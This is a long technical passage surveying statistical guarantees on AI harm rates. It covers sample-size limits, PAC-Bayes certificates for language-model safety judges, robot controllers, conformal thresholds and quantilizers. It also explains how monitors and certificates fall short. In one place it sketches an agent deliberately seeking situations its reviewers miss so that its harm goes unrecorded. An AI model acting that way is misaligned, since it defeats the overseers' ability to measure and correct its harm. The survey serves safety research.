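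*Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) studies a weaker guarantee for yes-or-no outcomes such as harm. The interval must contain an action's true harm probability with, say, 95% confidence, on average over actions. Here too, if the method has to work for every distribution and descriptions never repeat, the intervals do not shrink to zero as the log grows. If every action has a 1% chance of harm, Barber's formula implies that the average interval must be at least 10 percentage points long at 95% confidence, 50 points at 99% and 95 points at 99.9%. The log would look the same if a tenth of all actions had a 10% chance of harm and the others had none, so the intervals must also be valid in that case.

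Barber mentions calibration as an alternative target, but it is much weaker. A forecast of 1% for every action is calibrated whether each action has a 1% risk of harm or one in a hundred is certain to do harm and the rest are harmless.

Calibration within groups is stronger. It requires that one in a hundred database deletions with a 1% forecast does harm, and likewise for payments and every other group on a list the designers fix in advance. If the actions certain to do harm make up one kind of database deletion, and that kind is on the list, its forecast must rise to 100%. But the forecast for harmful actions can stay at 1% if they have nothing in common that anyone thought to list.

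Bounding the harm rate separately for more groups requires more data. With 10,000 harmless records, the designers can certify an overall harm rate of at most 0.03% with 95% confidence. If they divide the same records equally among 20 kinds of action and want all 20 bounds to hold at once, they have 500 records for each kind and can only certify a harm rate of at most 1.2% for each.

The groups may also overlap, and there may be infinitely many of them. For prediction intervals, Barber and colleagues give a method that works well if the VC dimension of the class of groups is far below δn/(ln n)², where n is the number of records and δ is the smallest share of cases a group can have. With 10,000 records and groups of at least 10%, this is about 12, so the method might handle groups defined by a threshold on a weighted sum of a few features. If the VC dimension is above roughly twice the number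 of records, a closely related requirement is again no easier to meet than with arbitrary groups.

These impossibility results do not apply when the same case can occur repeatedly. A language model draws its answers at random, so a tester can give it the same prompt thousands of times. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses Clopper–Pearson intervals, exact confidence intervals for a proportion, to bound the probability of a harmful answer to one fixed prompt.

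Sampling many answers to the same request can reveal harmful ones that a single answer misses. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five open-weight models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. The number of samples also affected how the models ranked. Qwen2.5-7B looked worse than Llama-3.1-8B in small samples but better after 1,000 answers per request.

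A per-prompt bound covers only that prompt, and Angell and colleagues found that innocuous rewording could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. This approach also works only for actions that testers can repeat under identical conditions, such as generating text. Testers can't repeat a payment this way, because the recipient has already received the first one.

### How many clean trials does rare harm require?

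To certify a harm rate of at most one in a million with 95% confidence, the designers need a run of harmless trials long enough that it would have at most a 5% chance of occurring if the rate were one in a million. This takes about 3 million independent trials, or about 4.7 million if one of them causes harm.

These numbers apply to a system that the designers fixed before the test. If they instead used the same log to choose a posterior over filters, and the posterior's KL divergence from the prior is 50 nats, the binary-KL form of the PAC-Bayes bound requires about 63 million harmless records. Testing the chosen filter on fresh records takes far fewer.

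Public safety benchmarks are much smaller. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a perfect result on AdvBench's 520 prompts limits the harm rate to 0.57% with 95% confidence. A model that does harm on one prompt in a thousand would have a 59% chance of a perfect result. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviews has 2,100 items, so a perfect result on it would give a bound of 0.14%. Many prompts are also variations on a template, so the trials are not independent. If prompts come in families of ten and the correlation within a family is 0.1, the effective number of trials is approximately the actual number divided by 1.9, by a standard formula.

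Kaur objects to the conclusion that benchmarks are worthless, because a few hundred prompts are enough to test for harms that occur 1% of the time. But if a harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 trials with no harm would less than double the odds of half that rate relative to the full rate. For harms this rare, Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence instead of building larger benchmarks.

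Engineers faced this problem long before language models. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a typical requirement for aircraft control, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. Testers would wait about 10 billion hours for the first failure, which is over a million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Extrapolating from the rate at which bugs appeared during testing did not help. For one program, the trend suggested that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. The exception was a system that rarely receives inputs but can be tested quickly. If it receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days.

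AI agents can be closer to this exception. If a simulated action takes a minute, 3 million trials take nearly six years on one machine but about two days on a thousand. A bound of one in a million per action is then feasible if the simulation is accurate and someone can judge the results. But that bound may not be strict enough. As Angell and colleagues point out, a model with this harm rate that answers a million queries a day gives one harmful answer a day on average.

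The required number of trials grows in proportion to use. To be 95% confident that a system will do harm no more than once, on average, in its next N actions, the designers need about 3N harmless trials. To be equally confident that the chance of any harm in those N actions is at most 1%, they need about 300N. If N is a year of use, that means 300 years of harmless operation at the same volume. After updating the model, the designers have to start the count again unless they can show that the update didn't raise the risk.

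Testers can reduce the number of samples they need by making harm more common in the test. Angell and colleagues steer a model's internal activations to make it less safe, sample from the altered model, and weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. This *importance sampling* matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The result is an estimate, not a certificate, because the samples will probably miss any way of doing harm that the original model has but the altered model rarely shows. Nazeri and colleagues object in general that such estimates come without guarantees. They also search for likely harmful answers and add up their exact probabilities. This gives a guaranteed lower bound on harm, which can show that a model is dangerous but cannot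 show that it is safe.

If a harm requires several steps in a row, testing each step separately can save many more tests. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses evaluations that start an agent from a prepared state before each step. Suppose a harmful task has four steps and the agent fails all ten tests of each step. If any failure sends the agent back to the beginning, we can conclude from these 40 tests, with 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts at single steps. To reach the same conclusion by testing whole campaigns, we would need 368 campaigns of 169 attempts each, with the agent never completing the task. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, however, the 40 tests support the same 1% limit for only 10 attempts.

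These certificates assume that the success rates from the tests limit the agent's chances after every possible history, not just on average. The paper gives a counterexample in which the agent happens to find a working password in 1% of campaigns and then succeeds at everything, while in the rest it always fails. When two steps are tested separately from a fresh start, each has a success rate of 1%. Multiplying these rates gives a 0.01% chance of completing both steps with one try at each, but the real chance is 1%.

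### Harm that nobody records

All of these bounds limit only the rate of recorded harms. If reviewers notice only a tenth of the harms that occur, a certified rate of one in a million allows a real rate of one in 100,000. To correct for this, the designers need a lower bound on the share of harms that reviewers notice, which they could get by planting harmful cases in the log. If the reviewers catch all of 300 planted cases, the designers can be 95% confident that reviewers catch at least 99% of such cases. This applies only to the kinds of harm that the designers thought to plant.

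Alternatively, the designers could re-examine records that the reviewers marked as harmless. If a perfect second check of 1,000 such records finds no missed harm, that result limits the share of missed harms among records marked harmless to 0.3%, which is 3,000 times the certified rate of one in a million. To match that rate, the second check would have to cover about 3 million records. A bound on unrecorded harm has the same sample-size problem as the original bound, and its labels take more work to obtain.

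A program often does the labelling. Nazeri and colleagues define harm as whatever a safety oracle flags, and the oracle can be a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a human moderator. The mathematics is the same in each case, but a bound on banned words gives little information about fraud. Angell and colleagues use a classifier that scores answers from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and count scores of 0.75 and above as harmful. Kaur points out that the same model would have a higher harm rate under a stricter judge.

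The error rate also depends on what is counted. Kaur cites the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 test prompts led to an answer judged more harmful than a standard refusal. This gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that lead to such an answer. But the model answered each prompt five times, and users receive individual answers. The card did not give the number of harmful answers, so nobody can calculate the rate per answer.

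Bengio and colleagues treat harm as any event that either happens or does not, and they leave the source of data about it to future work. They consider it impractical to label enough examples by hand. They hope a system can learn to interpret safety rules in ordinary language, with a probability for each possible reading. When they discuss tampering, they consider a record that is accurate except in a few situations that are hard to reach. Those situations hardly affect the record, so the share of harms that reviewers notice looks close to 100%. An agent that benefits from harmful actions has a reason to seek out those situations, and the harm it does there never enters the data that the designers use to calculate the bound.

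## How tight are the certificates computed for real systems?

Researchers have computed certificates for image classifiers, small robots, and language models that judge other models' output. The certified error rates range from about 2% to 40%, and none is close to the rates that matter for rare harms. Comparing each certified rate with the error rate on fresh cases shows how much of it is statistical margin and how much is real error, which more data would not remove.

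### Certifying a language-model judge

Lamb and colleagues studied judges that read a prompt and a response and classify the pair as safe or unsafe. They took five guardrail models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, two from the Llama Guard 3 family and three from the Qwen3Guard family, and adapted each one to the safety rules of four public benchmarks. They used the same records to train the adaptation and to certify it.

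The bound doesn't count the pretrained model's bits, so the certificate depends on how many bits the adaptation takes. The usual method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), adds small trainable matrices throughout the model. Even after compression, these took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits on the largest benchmark. The most compact alternative trains one number per layer, which makes 32 numbers for the larger Llama Guard model. Each number is rounded to one of three values and stored in 2 bits, so all 32 take 64 bits. But the decoder also needs a scale to turn the rounded values back into weights, and a 16-bit scale for each layer adds 512 bits. Lamb and colleagues made all the layers share one scale, which reduced the total from 576 bits to 80.

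With 10,000 records, the 80 bits contribute 63 nats and the confidence term adds 8. Even an adaptor that makes no errors on those records therefore gets a certificate no better than 0.7% at 95% confidence. Each additional 100 bits would add about 0.7 percentage points. On the smallest benchmark, with 792 records, the best possible certificate is 8.4% for 80 bits and 41% for 576 bits.

The actual judges do make errors. These are the results for Qwen3Guard-8B, where an error is any disagreement with the benchmark's safety label and the confidence is 95%:

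| Benchmark | Cases covered | Records | Certified error | Test error | Test error with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | Jailbreak attempts, answered by a mix of ten open-weight models | 792 | 36.0% | 15.8% | 9.7% |
| OpenAI Moderation | User prompts without responses | 1,344 | 26.5% | 14.3% | 10.7% |
| Aegis 2.0 | Prompts and answers from Mistral-7B | 28,984 | 17.8% | 15.1% | 11.2% |
| BeaverTails | Answers from Alpaca-7B | 300,567 | 16.9% | 16.2% | 14.1% |

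On Egida, more than half of the certified figure is margin. On BeaverTails the margin is only 0.7 points, so the certificate is about as tight as it can be and more records would hardly lower it. Model size has little effect on the certificate, which is 17.4% on BeaverTails for the model with 0.6 billion weights.

The LoRA judges make fewer errors on every benchmark, but all of their certificates are vacuous, so designers who want a non-vacuous certificate have to accept a somewhat worse judge. Among the compressed judges, rounding to 2 bits generally gave the tightest certificates when there were few records. On the two larger benchmarks, 4 bits was usually better, because the extra bits loosened the certificates less than the errors from coarser rounding did.

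Lamb and colleagues also certified the Brier score, the average squared difference between the judge's probability and the label. A judge that ignores its input and always answers 50% has a Brier score of 0.25. The certificates on Egida are between 0.31 and 0.34, which is not formally vacuous but is worse than that judge's score. On BeaverTails they are between 0.13 and 0.16.

The benchmarks are public, and the certificates would be void if the guardrail models had already been trained on them. Lamb and colleagues say only that they are not aware of any such training. Each certificate also applies to only one source of text. The BeaverTails figure is for answers from Alpaca-7B, so a firm that wants to screen a different model needs a new labelled sample. The adaptor is already fixed by then, so the firm can use the new sample as an ordinary test set, with no complexity penalty in the bound.

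### From judge error to harm

As with the filters, the judge's risk is an upper bound on the share of outputs that are harmful and pass. On BeaverTails, harmful answers that Qwen3Guard-8B passes make up at most 16.9% of all answers. "Harmful" means that the text is labeled unsafe in the benchmark. On Egida, for example, the label is the majority vote of five annotators.

Users see only the outputs that pass, so the harm rate among those is more relevant to them. To bound it, the designers divide the certified risk by the share of outputs that pass. A certified risk of 16.9% gives a bound of 18.8% if the judge passes 90% of outputs, and 33.8% if it passes half. The pass rate depends only on the judge's verdicts, so the designers can measure it on fresh outputs without labels, but they need a lower confidence limit for it. If the judge passes 5,000 of 10,000 outputs, the true pass rate is at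 least 49.2% with 95% confidence, and the harm rate among passed outputs is at most 34.4%. The risk bound and the pass-rate bound each fail with probability at most 5%, so the combined confidence is at least 90%.

The designers may also want to know what share of harmful outputs the judge misses. They can bound this by dividing the certified risk by the share of outputs that are harmful, but the bound is informative only if the certified risk is lower than that share. If 10% of outputs are harmful, a judge with a certified risk of 16.9% could pass all of them. Even with no judge, at most 10% of outputs would be harmful and reach a user. Safety benchmarks contain many harmful cases by design, but such cases may be rare in ordinary use.

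The designers can avoid much of this problem by choosing the judge by its total errors but certifying its harmful passes directly. Suppose a judge with an 80-bit adaptor errs on 16% of 10,000 records, but only 2% of the records are harmful ones that it passed. The certificate is 20.7% for all errors and 4.1% for harmful passes.

### Exact intervals and conformal risk control

If the judge is fixed before the test, the designers need no prior and can use an exact Clopper–Pearson interval. After n cases without errors, the upper limit on the error rate at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). With 10,000 cases the limit is 0.03%, compared with 0.7% for the 80-bit adaptor that learned from the same number of records.

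Nazeri and colleagues computed each interval for a single prompt, with one model at one sampling setting. Even in runs where the safety check flagged no answers, the upper limits at 95% confidence ranged from 3.8% to 28.4%. They used two-sided intervals, which put 0.025 in the formula in place of 0.05, so these limits correspond to 95 and 11 answers. Each run generated the same total amount of text, so shorter answers meant more trials and a tighter bound. Such an interval is valid when the number of trials is chosen in advance, and testers who keep sampling until the limit looks low enough lose the stated confidence.

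*Conformal risk control* uses held-out records to set a guardrail's threshold. Suppose a judge gives each output a danger score, and the designers want at most 1% of outputs to be harmful and still pass. With 1,000 held-out records, they choose the most permissive threshold at which the number of harmful passes plus one is at most 1% of 1,001, which allows nine harmful passes. The "plus one" accounts for the possibility that the next output is also a harmful pass.

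If the designers already had the next record, they could choose the most permissive threshold with at most 1% harmful passes among all 1,001 records. If every order of the records is equally likely, the new record is no more likely than any other to be a harmful pass, so its chance of being one would be at most 1%. The threshold they actually choose is at least as strict, because they assume the worst about the record they don't have. A stricter threshold can't add harmful passes, so the 1% limit still holds.

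This 1% is an average over both the draw of the held-out records and the next output. An unlucky set of records can produce a threshold with a higher harm rate, which then applies to every later output. If the designers want 95% confidence that their chosen threshold keeps the harm rate within 1%, they can start from the strictest threshold, loosen it in steps fixed beforehand, and stop before the harmful passes exceed four, instead of the nine allowed under the average guarantee. Neither version limits how many harmless outputs the judge blocks.

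### When does PAC-Bayes beat a held-out set?

A held-out set requires the designers to keep some records out of training, while PAC-Bayes lets them train and certify on every record. Both methods bound the binary KL divergence between the observed error rate and the true one. The held-out bound is ln(1/δ) divided by the number of held-out records. The PAC-Bayes bound is the adaptor's description length plus a confidence term, divided by the number of all records. For an 80-bit adaptor, 10,000 records and 95% confidence, the numerators are 3 nats for the held-out bound and 71 nats for PAC-Bayes. If the observed error rates are the same, the held-out set therefore gives the tighter certificate when it contains more than 4.2% of the records. For an adaptor of about 300 bits, the threshold is 1.3%.

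Lamb and colleagues found a similar pattern. When they held out very few records, PAC-Bayes certificates were tighter than held-out bounds by up to 27 points on Egida and 24 on OpenAI Moderation. The held-out bounds became the tighter of the two when around 10% of records were held out on these benchmarks (only 79 cases for Egida), and when around 1% were held out on Aegis, where the best adaptors are longer. On BeaverTails the two methods stayed within 3 points of each other.

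With a held-out set, the judge also does not have to be compressible. Suppose the designers hold out 158 of the 792 Egida records, train an ordinary LoRA judge on the rest, and find 16 errors among the 158. The exact upper limit on the error rate is then 15.0%, less than half of the 36.0% in the table, and it applies to a better judge. This assumes that training on a fifth fewer records leaves the error rate near 10%. For a LoRA adaptor of 0.8 million bits that errs on 14% of cases, certifying an error rate of 16% would take about 360 million labelled records with the PAC-Bayes bound and fewer than 2,000 with a held-out set.

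PAC-Bayes is therefore useful mainly when labels are so scarce that holding out even a few dozen records would noticeably weaken the judge. It also covers any choice among adaptors the designers make after seeing the data, as long as the bound's complexity term includes the bits that describe the choice. But the judge with the tightest certificate is not necessarily the best one. For one Llama Guard model, choosing the adaptor with the tightest certificate led to an average test error of 21.7% over the four benchmarks, compared with 20.9% when Lamb and colleagues chose the one with the lowest error on a held-out tenth of the records.

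Lamb and colleagues also argue that their PAC-Bayes bound links a judge's generalization to how simple its adaptation is, whereas a held-out test gives no insight into why the judge generalizes. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, likewise concede that a standard Hoeffding bound on their frozen model would be tighter than the one they derive from its internal features. Insight into generalization is a good reason to study such bounds, but it doesn't help an operator who needs the lowest valid bound for a particular judge.

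Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, certify an image classification network without compressing or changing it. They train a second, simpler classifier that has its own certificate, then measure how often the two disagree on unlabelled images. If they disagree on at most 5% of images, their error rates differ by at most 5 points, so the network's error rate is at most the simpler classifier's certified bound plus 5 points.

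They tested this on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR10). The loss was 1 for each wrong label, the certificates covered new images from the same source, and the confidence was 99%:

| Method used to certify the simpler classifier | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Test on training images it had not used | 1.8% | 17.4% |
| Code length | 3.5% | 35.1% |
| PAC-Bayes | 4.8% | 28.1% |
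| *Test error of the network itself* | *0.5%* | *5.8%* |

The simplest method, which trained the second classifier on a random subset of the labelled images and tested it on the rest, gave the best certificates. In the PAC-Bayes version, Bazinet and colleagues first trained a network on 20% of the data for digits and 60% or 70% for photographs, and centred the prior on it. The final KL divergences were only 4.7 and 1.6 nats, so the posterior had hardly moved from the prior, and the bound was close to an ordinary test of the pretrained network on the remaining data.

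All three certificates for photographs are far above the network's own error rate, because the bound counts every disagreement as the network's error, even when the network is right and the simpler classifier is wrong. If the designers have 10,000 labelled test images, they can skip the simpler classifier, because an error rate of 5.8% on that many images certifies a true error rate of at most about 6.4% at 99% confidence. The method makes sense if labels are expensive and unlabelled cases are plentiful. It could also certify LoRA judges, but their certificates would always be higher than the compact judge's, even though the LoRA judges make fewer errors.

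### Robots in new environments

The systems described so far only classify. In *PAC-Bayes Control*, Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018) applied the same theory to robots, and described their work as the first attempt to give such guarantees for learned controllers with realistic dynamics and sensors. Each record is a whole environment, such as a field of obstacles or an object to grasp. In the obstacle task, the loss is 1 if the robot hits anything in a run of 100 time steps. The certificate therefore bounds the risk of a collision per run, so the designers don't have to add up the risks of individual actions.

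To get the loss of every policy on every record, which a log cannot provide, Majumdar and colleagues used a simulator that could run any policy in any of the training environments, at about a hundredth of a second per run. They used the binary-KL form of the bound. All the certificates have 99% confidence and cover new environments or objects from the distribution that produced the training set:

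| Task | Training environments | Certified success | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles, 50 candidate policies | 100 | 82.2% | 91.3% |
| Same | 1,000 | 87.9% | 91.2% |
| Same | 10,000 | 90.4% | 91.7% |
| Avoiding obstacles, policies with 10 continuous parameters | 100 | 77.6% | 92.5% |
| Grasping objects with a neural network | 2,000 | 70.6% | 82.0% |
| Drone avoiding obstacles, 100 candidate policies | 1,000 | 88.6% | 18 of 20 flights |

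The obstacle-avoidance certificates are tight because there are only 50 candidate policies. With equal prior weights, the KL divergence from the prior is at most 3.9 nats, even when all the weight goes on one policy, and this is less than the confidence term. The neural network for grasping has a much larger space of policies, and its certificate is more than 11 percentage points below its measured success rate. Minimizing the bound seems to have improved the grasping policy, since a network with the same architecture, trained only to do well on the 2,000 objects, succeeded less often on new ones, at about 78%.

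The measured rates for obstacle avoidance come from 100,000 fresh simulated environments. Such a test gives a tighter certificate than the PAC-Bayes bound. For the policy trained on 1,000 environments, it limits the collision rate to about 9.0% at 99% confidence, compared with 12.1% from the PAC-Bayes bound. Designers therefore don't need a PAC-Bayes bound if a simulator can generate as many environments as they want, but it is useful when the environments come from a limited collection, such as scans of real objects or buildings.

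The drone result is the only one from real hardware. Two failures in 20 flights are consistent with the certified success rate of 88.6% but cannot confirm it, because the flights alone give an exact lower limit of 72% at 95% confidence. The certificate applies to simulated environments and a model of the drone's motion that Majumdar and colleagues fitted to flight data. Whether it holds for real flights depends on that model's accuracy. They also derived a looser bound for environments that differ from the training set by a known amount.

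*Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu, Ren and colleagues, 2022) later combined this approach with a safety filter. The robot has one policy for the task and a backup policy trained to avoid danger. While the robot explores during the move from simulation to the lab, a supervisor blocks unsafe actions. For the move from the lab to the real world, a PAC-Bayes bound gives lower limits on the robot's expected performance and safety in environments it has not seen. The bound depends only on how the robot performs in the sampled environments, so it holds even if the backup policy's estimate of danger is wrong.

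## Can the learner be compared with something known to be safe?

The certificates for judges and robots come from counting the learner's own errors after training. Designers can also get an absolute bound before training, without assuming that any hypothesis is true, by comparing the learner with a comparator they already know to be nearly harmless. The usual comparator, the best hypothesis in the class, gives only a relative guarantee because nobody knows in advance how much harm it does.

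Without that knowledge, a small excess does not rule out a great deal of harm. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count a treatment as harmful if it leaves a patient worse off than a reference treatment would have. Their algorithm looks for the policy with the highest average outcome minus β times the harm rate. They prove that the learned policy's harm approaches that of the optimal policy, provided that the best and second-best treatments are rarely almost equal. But the optimal policy can itself harm patients when the benefits outweigh the penalty. In their example, four patients each face two decisions between surgery and medication. Choosing surgery both times gives a total outcome of 30, and switching to medication at the second decision gives 29. Surgery at the second decision harms half the patients, yet it is part of the optimal policy if β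 is below 0.5.

On simulated records of 8,916 HIV patients, the estimated harm rate was 26.8% with no penalty, 12.2% with β = 3 and 6.5% with β = 7. More data would bring the learned policy closer to the optimum for its β, but would not lower that optimum's harm rate. Li and colleagues show that the optimal policy for a given β is also the best policy under some cap on harm, but that cap depends on the unknown distribution.

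### Refusal as the comparator

A filter that blocks everything never lets harm through. Suppose the designers add this filter to the class, charge r for every refusal, and charge c for every harmful action that passes. Always refusing then costs exactly r per proposal, whatever the distribution, so nobody has to estimate its risk. Let ε be the bound on excess risk for losses between 0 and 1. Here losses go up to c, so the excess is at most cε. The learner's risk is at least c times its harm rate, which gives

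c × harm rate ≤ r + cε, and therefore harm rate ≤ r/c + ε.

With a million filters, 100,000 records and 99% confidence, ε is about 0.02. If harm is weighted a thousand times as heavily as a refusal, r/c is 0.001 and the harm rate is at most 2.1%. If harm is weighted a million times as heavily, the bound is still 2.0%, because a higher weight shrinks r/c but not the statistical term ε.

The statistical term can be much smaller because this comparator's risk is so low. Suppose the designers give half the prior weight to the filter that always refuses, then choose the filter with the lowest binary-KL certificate. The chosen filter's certificate cannot be higher than that of always refusing, which is 0.16% for the same losses, number of records and confidence. The harm rate is therefore at most 0.16%, or 0.012% if refusals carry no loss. The designers know these limits before they collect any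 records, whereas an ordinary certificate might turn out to be 36%, as it did for one of the language-model judges.

This makes the filter less useful to its users. A filter that refuses everything satisfies the bound. With r/c = 0.001 and ε = 0.02, the relative guarantee doesn't rule out such a filter even if another one in the class makes no mistakes, because refusing everything adds only 0.001 to the risk, well within the tolerance. To get any limit on refusals, the designers need an ε well below r/c, so giving harm more weight makes usefulness harder to guarantee. Refusing must also be harmless, which is true for most payments but not for a car that stops on a motorway.

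### One-sided learning

A single price puts both kinds of error on one scale. Kalai, Kanade and Mansour (2009), in *Reliable Agnostic Learning*, set a separate standard for each. They had applications in mind where one kind of error is much worse, such as a spam filter that discards a genuine message. For a guardrail, the worse error is passing a harmful action. As *Distribution-independent Reliable Learning* (2014) sets out the definition, the learner must meet two conditions:

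- It makes the worse kind of error on at most ε of cases.
- Its rate of the other error is at most ε above that of the best hypothesis in the class that never makes the worse error.

So the limit on harm is absolute, and only the limit on needless blocks is relative. Neither limit assumes that some filter classifies every case correctly.

For a finite class, a simple rule achieves this. The designers discard every filter that passed a harmful action on the log, then choose the remaining filter with the fewest needless blocks. A filter with a substantial harm rate is very unlikely to pass no harmful actions on the log, so the bound on the chosen filter's harm rate shrinks as 1/n, a fast rate that normally requires a perfect filter. With a million filters, 100,000 records and 99% confidence, that harm rate is at most 0.019%. The best filter that never passes a harmful action always remains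 after the first step, so by uniform convergence the chosen filter needlessly blocks at most 2.0 percentage points more proposals than that filter.

The weak point is the requirement that the comparator never let a harmful action through. If every kind of action has some tiny chance of going wrong, only the filter that blocks everything qualifies. The limit on needless blocks then guarantees nothing, although the limit on harm still holds. *Reliable Learning of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals* (2024) notes similarly that if no hypothesis in the class avoids the worse type of error, the definition of reliable learning places essentially no requirement on the other type.

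Large classes also raise the problem of computation. Kalai and colleagues proved that any class that is agnostically learnable under a fixed distribution is also reliably learnable under it, as *Distribution-Independent Reliable Learning* reports. A weighting argument shows why this is plausible. Charge 1 for a harmful pass and ε for a needless block, and let B be the rate of needless blocks of the best filter that never passes harm. That filter's risk is εB. If an agnostic learner comes within ε² of it, then

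harm rate + ε × (rate of needless blocks) ≤ εB + ε².

The harm rate is therefore at most ε(B + ε), and the rate of needless blocks is at most B + ε. This method needs far more data than the simple rule above. With a million filters and ε = 1%, the general agnostic bound requires about 3.8 billion records, compared with about 400,000 for the simple rule. However, the method lets designers reuse an existing algorithm when they can't try every filter. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) lists several practical versions, such as giving the dangerous examples a much higher weight or passing only the actions that a standard classifier labels with the highest confidence.

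Reliable learning may even be easier than agnostic learning. One algorithm by Kalai and colleagues reliably learns rules that pass an action if it meets every condition on at least one of several lists, provided the algorithm can request the label of any case it constructs. Learning such rules agnostically, even for uniformly distributed inputs, was still a notorious open problem in 2014. Their other algorithm learns halfspaces and almost never makes either kind of error, but it sometimes abstains. A guardrail of this type would send the doubtful cases to a person, which would reduce the loss of usefulness but take up human time.

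The efficient methods for halfspaces so far have weak guarantees. Two of Huang and Juba's algorithms from 2025 keep the one-sided error within a certain factor of the best possible. If the best halfspace has a one-sided error of 0.01%, the guarantee is about 1% for Gaussian inputs and about 10% for a broader family of distributions, ignoring constants and logarithms. *Gaussian Partitioning for Reliable Learning of Multi-Index Models* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2026) treats a richer class, in which a filter could block every action inside a region with k flat sides. The inputs need not be Gaussian, but events that are rare under a Gaussian must also be rare among them. The running time is a power of the number of features, and the exponent grows only as the logarithm of k/ε. The method reduces the problem to learning from positive examples and imperfect unlabelled data, for which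 the best earlier method had an exponent that grew as a power of 1/ε even with a single flat side.

### Abstaining when the new cases are different

All the bounds so far in this section assume that new proposals resemble the log. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) drops that assumption by letting the learner abstain on any case. The learner receives labelled cases from a distribution P and unlabelled cases from another distribution Q, which can be anything. The guarantee limits the sum of its error rate on Q and its abstention rate on P.

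It can't limit abstentions on Q, because the new cases may be unlike anything in the training data. The best general bound is that the abstention rate on Q exceeds the rate on P by at most the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. If P and Q do not overlap, this bound allows the learner to abstain on every case from Q.

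Their algorithm, Rejectron, first trains an ordinary classifier h on the labelled cases. It then searches the class for another classifier that agrees with h on the training data but disagrees with it on many of the new cases. It abstains wherever the two disagree, and repeats the search on the remaining cases until it finds no such classifier. If the true rule belongs to the class, h then makes few errors on the new cases that remain. Otherwise, the true rule would agree with h on the training data and disagree with it on many of those cases, so the search would have found it and continued.

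The algorithm needs the new cases in advance, as a batch, because otherwise anyone who found a single error could repeat it endlessly, and a suspicious cluster is visible only in a batch. The method therefore suits a nightly check of uploaded images better than a guardrail that must decide about each action immediately. With a batch, the guarantee holds even against an adversary who knows h and picks the new cases to defeat it.

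The guarantee requires a lot of data. For filters that compare a weighted sum of ten features with a threshold, 100,000 labelled and 100,000 unlabelled cases guarantee, with 99% confidence, an error rate on Q of at most 20.8% and an abstention rate on P of at most 10.4%. With 10 million of each, the limits are 2.4% and 1.2%. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that in general no method can shrink both rates faster than 1/√n, even though the true rule belongs to the class.

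This proof assumes realizability, so the method replaces the assumption about the distribution with the assumption that the class contains the truth. If the best rule in the class errs on a fraction η of cases under both distributions, and the designers know η, a version of the algorithm still works. But no method can then guarantee that errors and abstentions together stay below about √η. If the best rule errs on one case in 10,000, for example, the lowest total that can be guaranteed is about 1%.

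Later work made this problem part of the theory of reliable learning. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* gives an algorithm that designers can build from any reliable learner. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove a limit on such algorithms. Even for regions with two flat sides and Gaussian training data, a broad family of algorithms that use the data only through averages needs resources that grow as the number of features to a power of order 1/ε². Their one-sided learner avoids this requirement but does not protect against arbitrary new distributions.

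Most of the abstentions affect people whose cases are missing from the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using the method where that would be unfair, and recommend collecting more varied data or not using machine learning instead.

### A trusted policy as the comparator

An agent that refuses to act is safe because it does nothing. A company may also have a policy that does useful work and has a good record, such as how its engineers repair its servers. An agent could imitate that policy exactly, but then it would be no better than the engineers. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced a compromise by Jessica Taylor, the *quantilizer*. Taylor worried about an agent that pursues its stated goal regardless of everything else, such as one that makes money on the stock market even if doing so causes a crash.

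Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the definition and the proofs. A q-quantilizer ranks the actions of the trusted *base* policy by the agent's own score, then draws at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.01, it picks from the best 1% of the repairs that the engineers might have chosen, in proportion to how often they would choose each one. No action becomes more than 1/q times as probable as it was under the base. Adding up over all the harmful actions gives

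harm rate of the quantilizer ≤ (harm rate of the base) / q.

If the engineers do harm once in a million repairs and q = 0.01, the quantilizer does harm at most once in 10,000. This bound holds for any score, even one from a world model that is completely wrong. The quantilizer reaches the bound in the worst case, when the score ranks every harmful repair in the top 1%. Limiting only the KL divergence from the base would give a far weaker guarantee. A 0.01-quantilizer can differ from its base by up to 4.6 nats, but a policy that only had to stay within 4.6 nats could do harm 38% of the time.

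Taylor also proved that a quantilizer has the best worst-case guarantee when all the designers know about the hidden costs is their average under the base, and single actions can be arbitrarily bad. Under the same conditions, he proved that a strategy that ever takes an action outside the base's repertoire has no guarantee. Carey adds that the result depends on limiting the hidden benefits. If unlimited hidden benefits are possible too, they can offset terrible actions in the base's average, and only exact imitation has a guarantee. The designers avoid this problem if they count harms, because a benefit elsewhere does not reduce the count.

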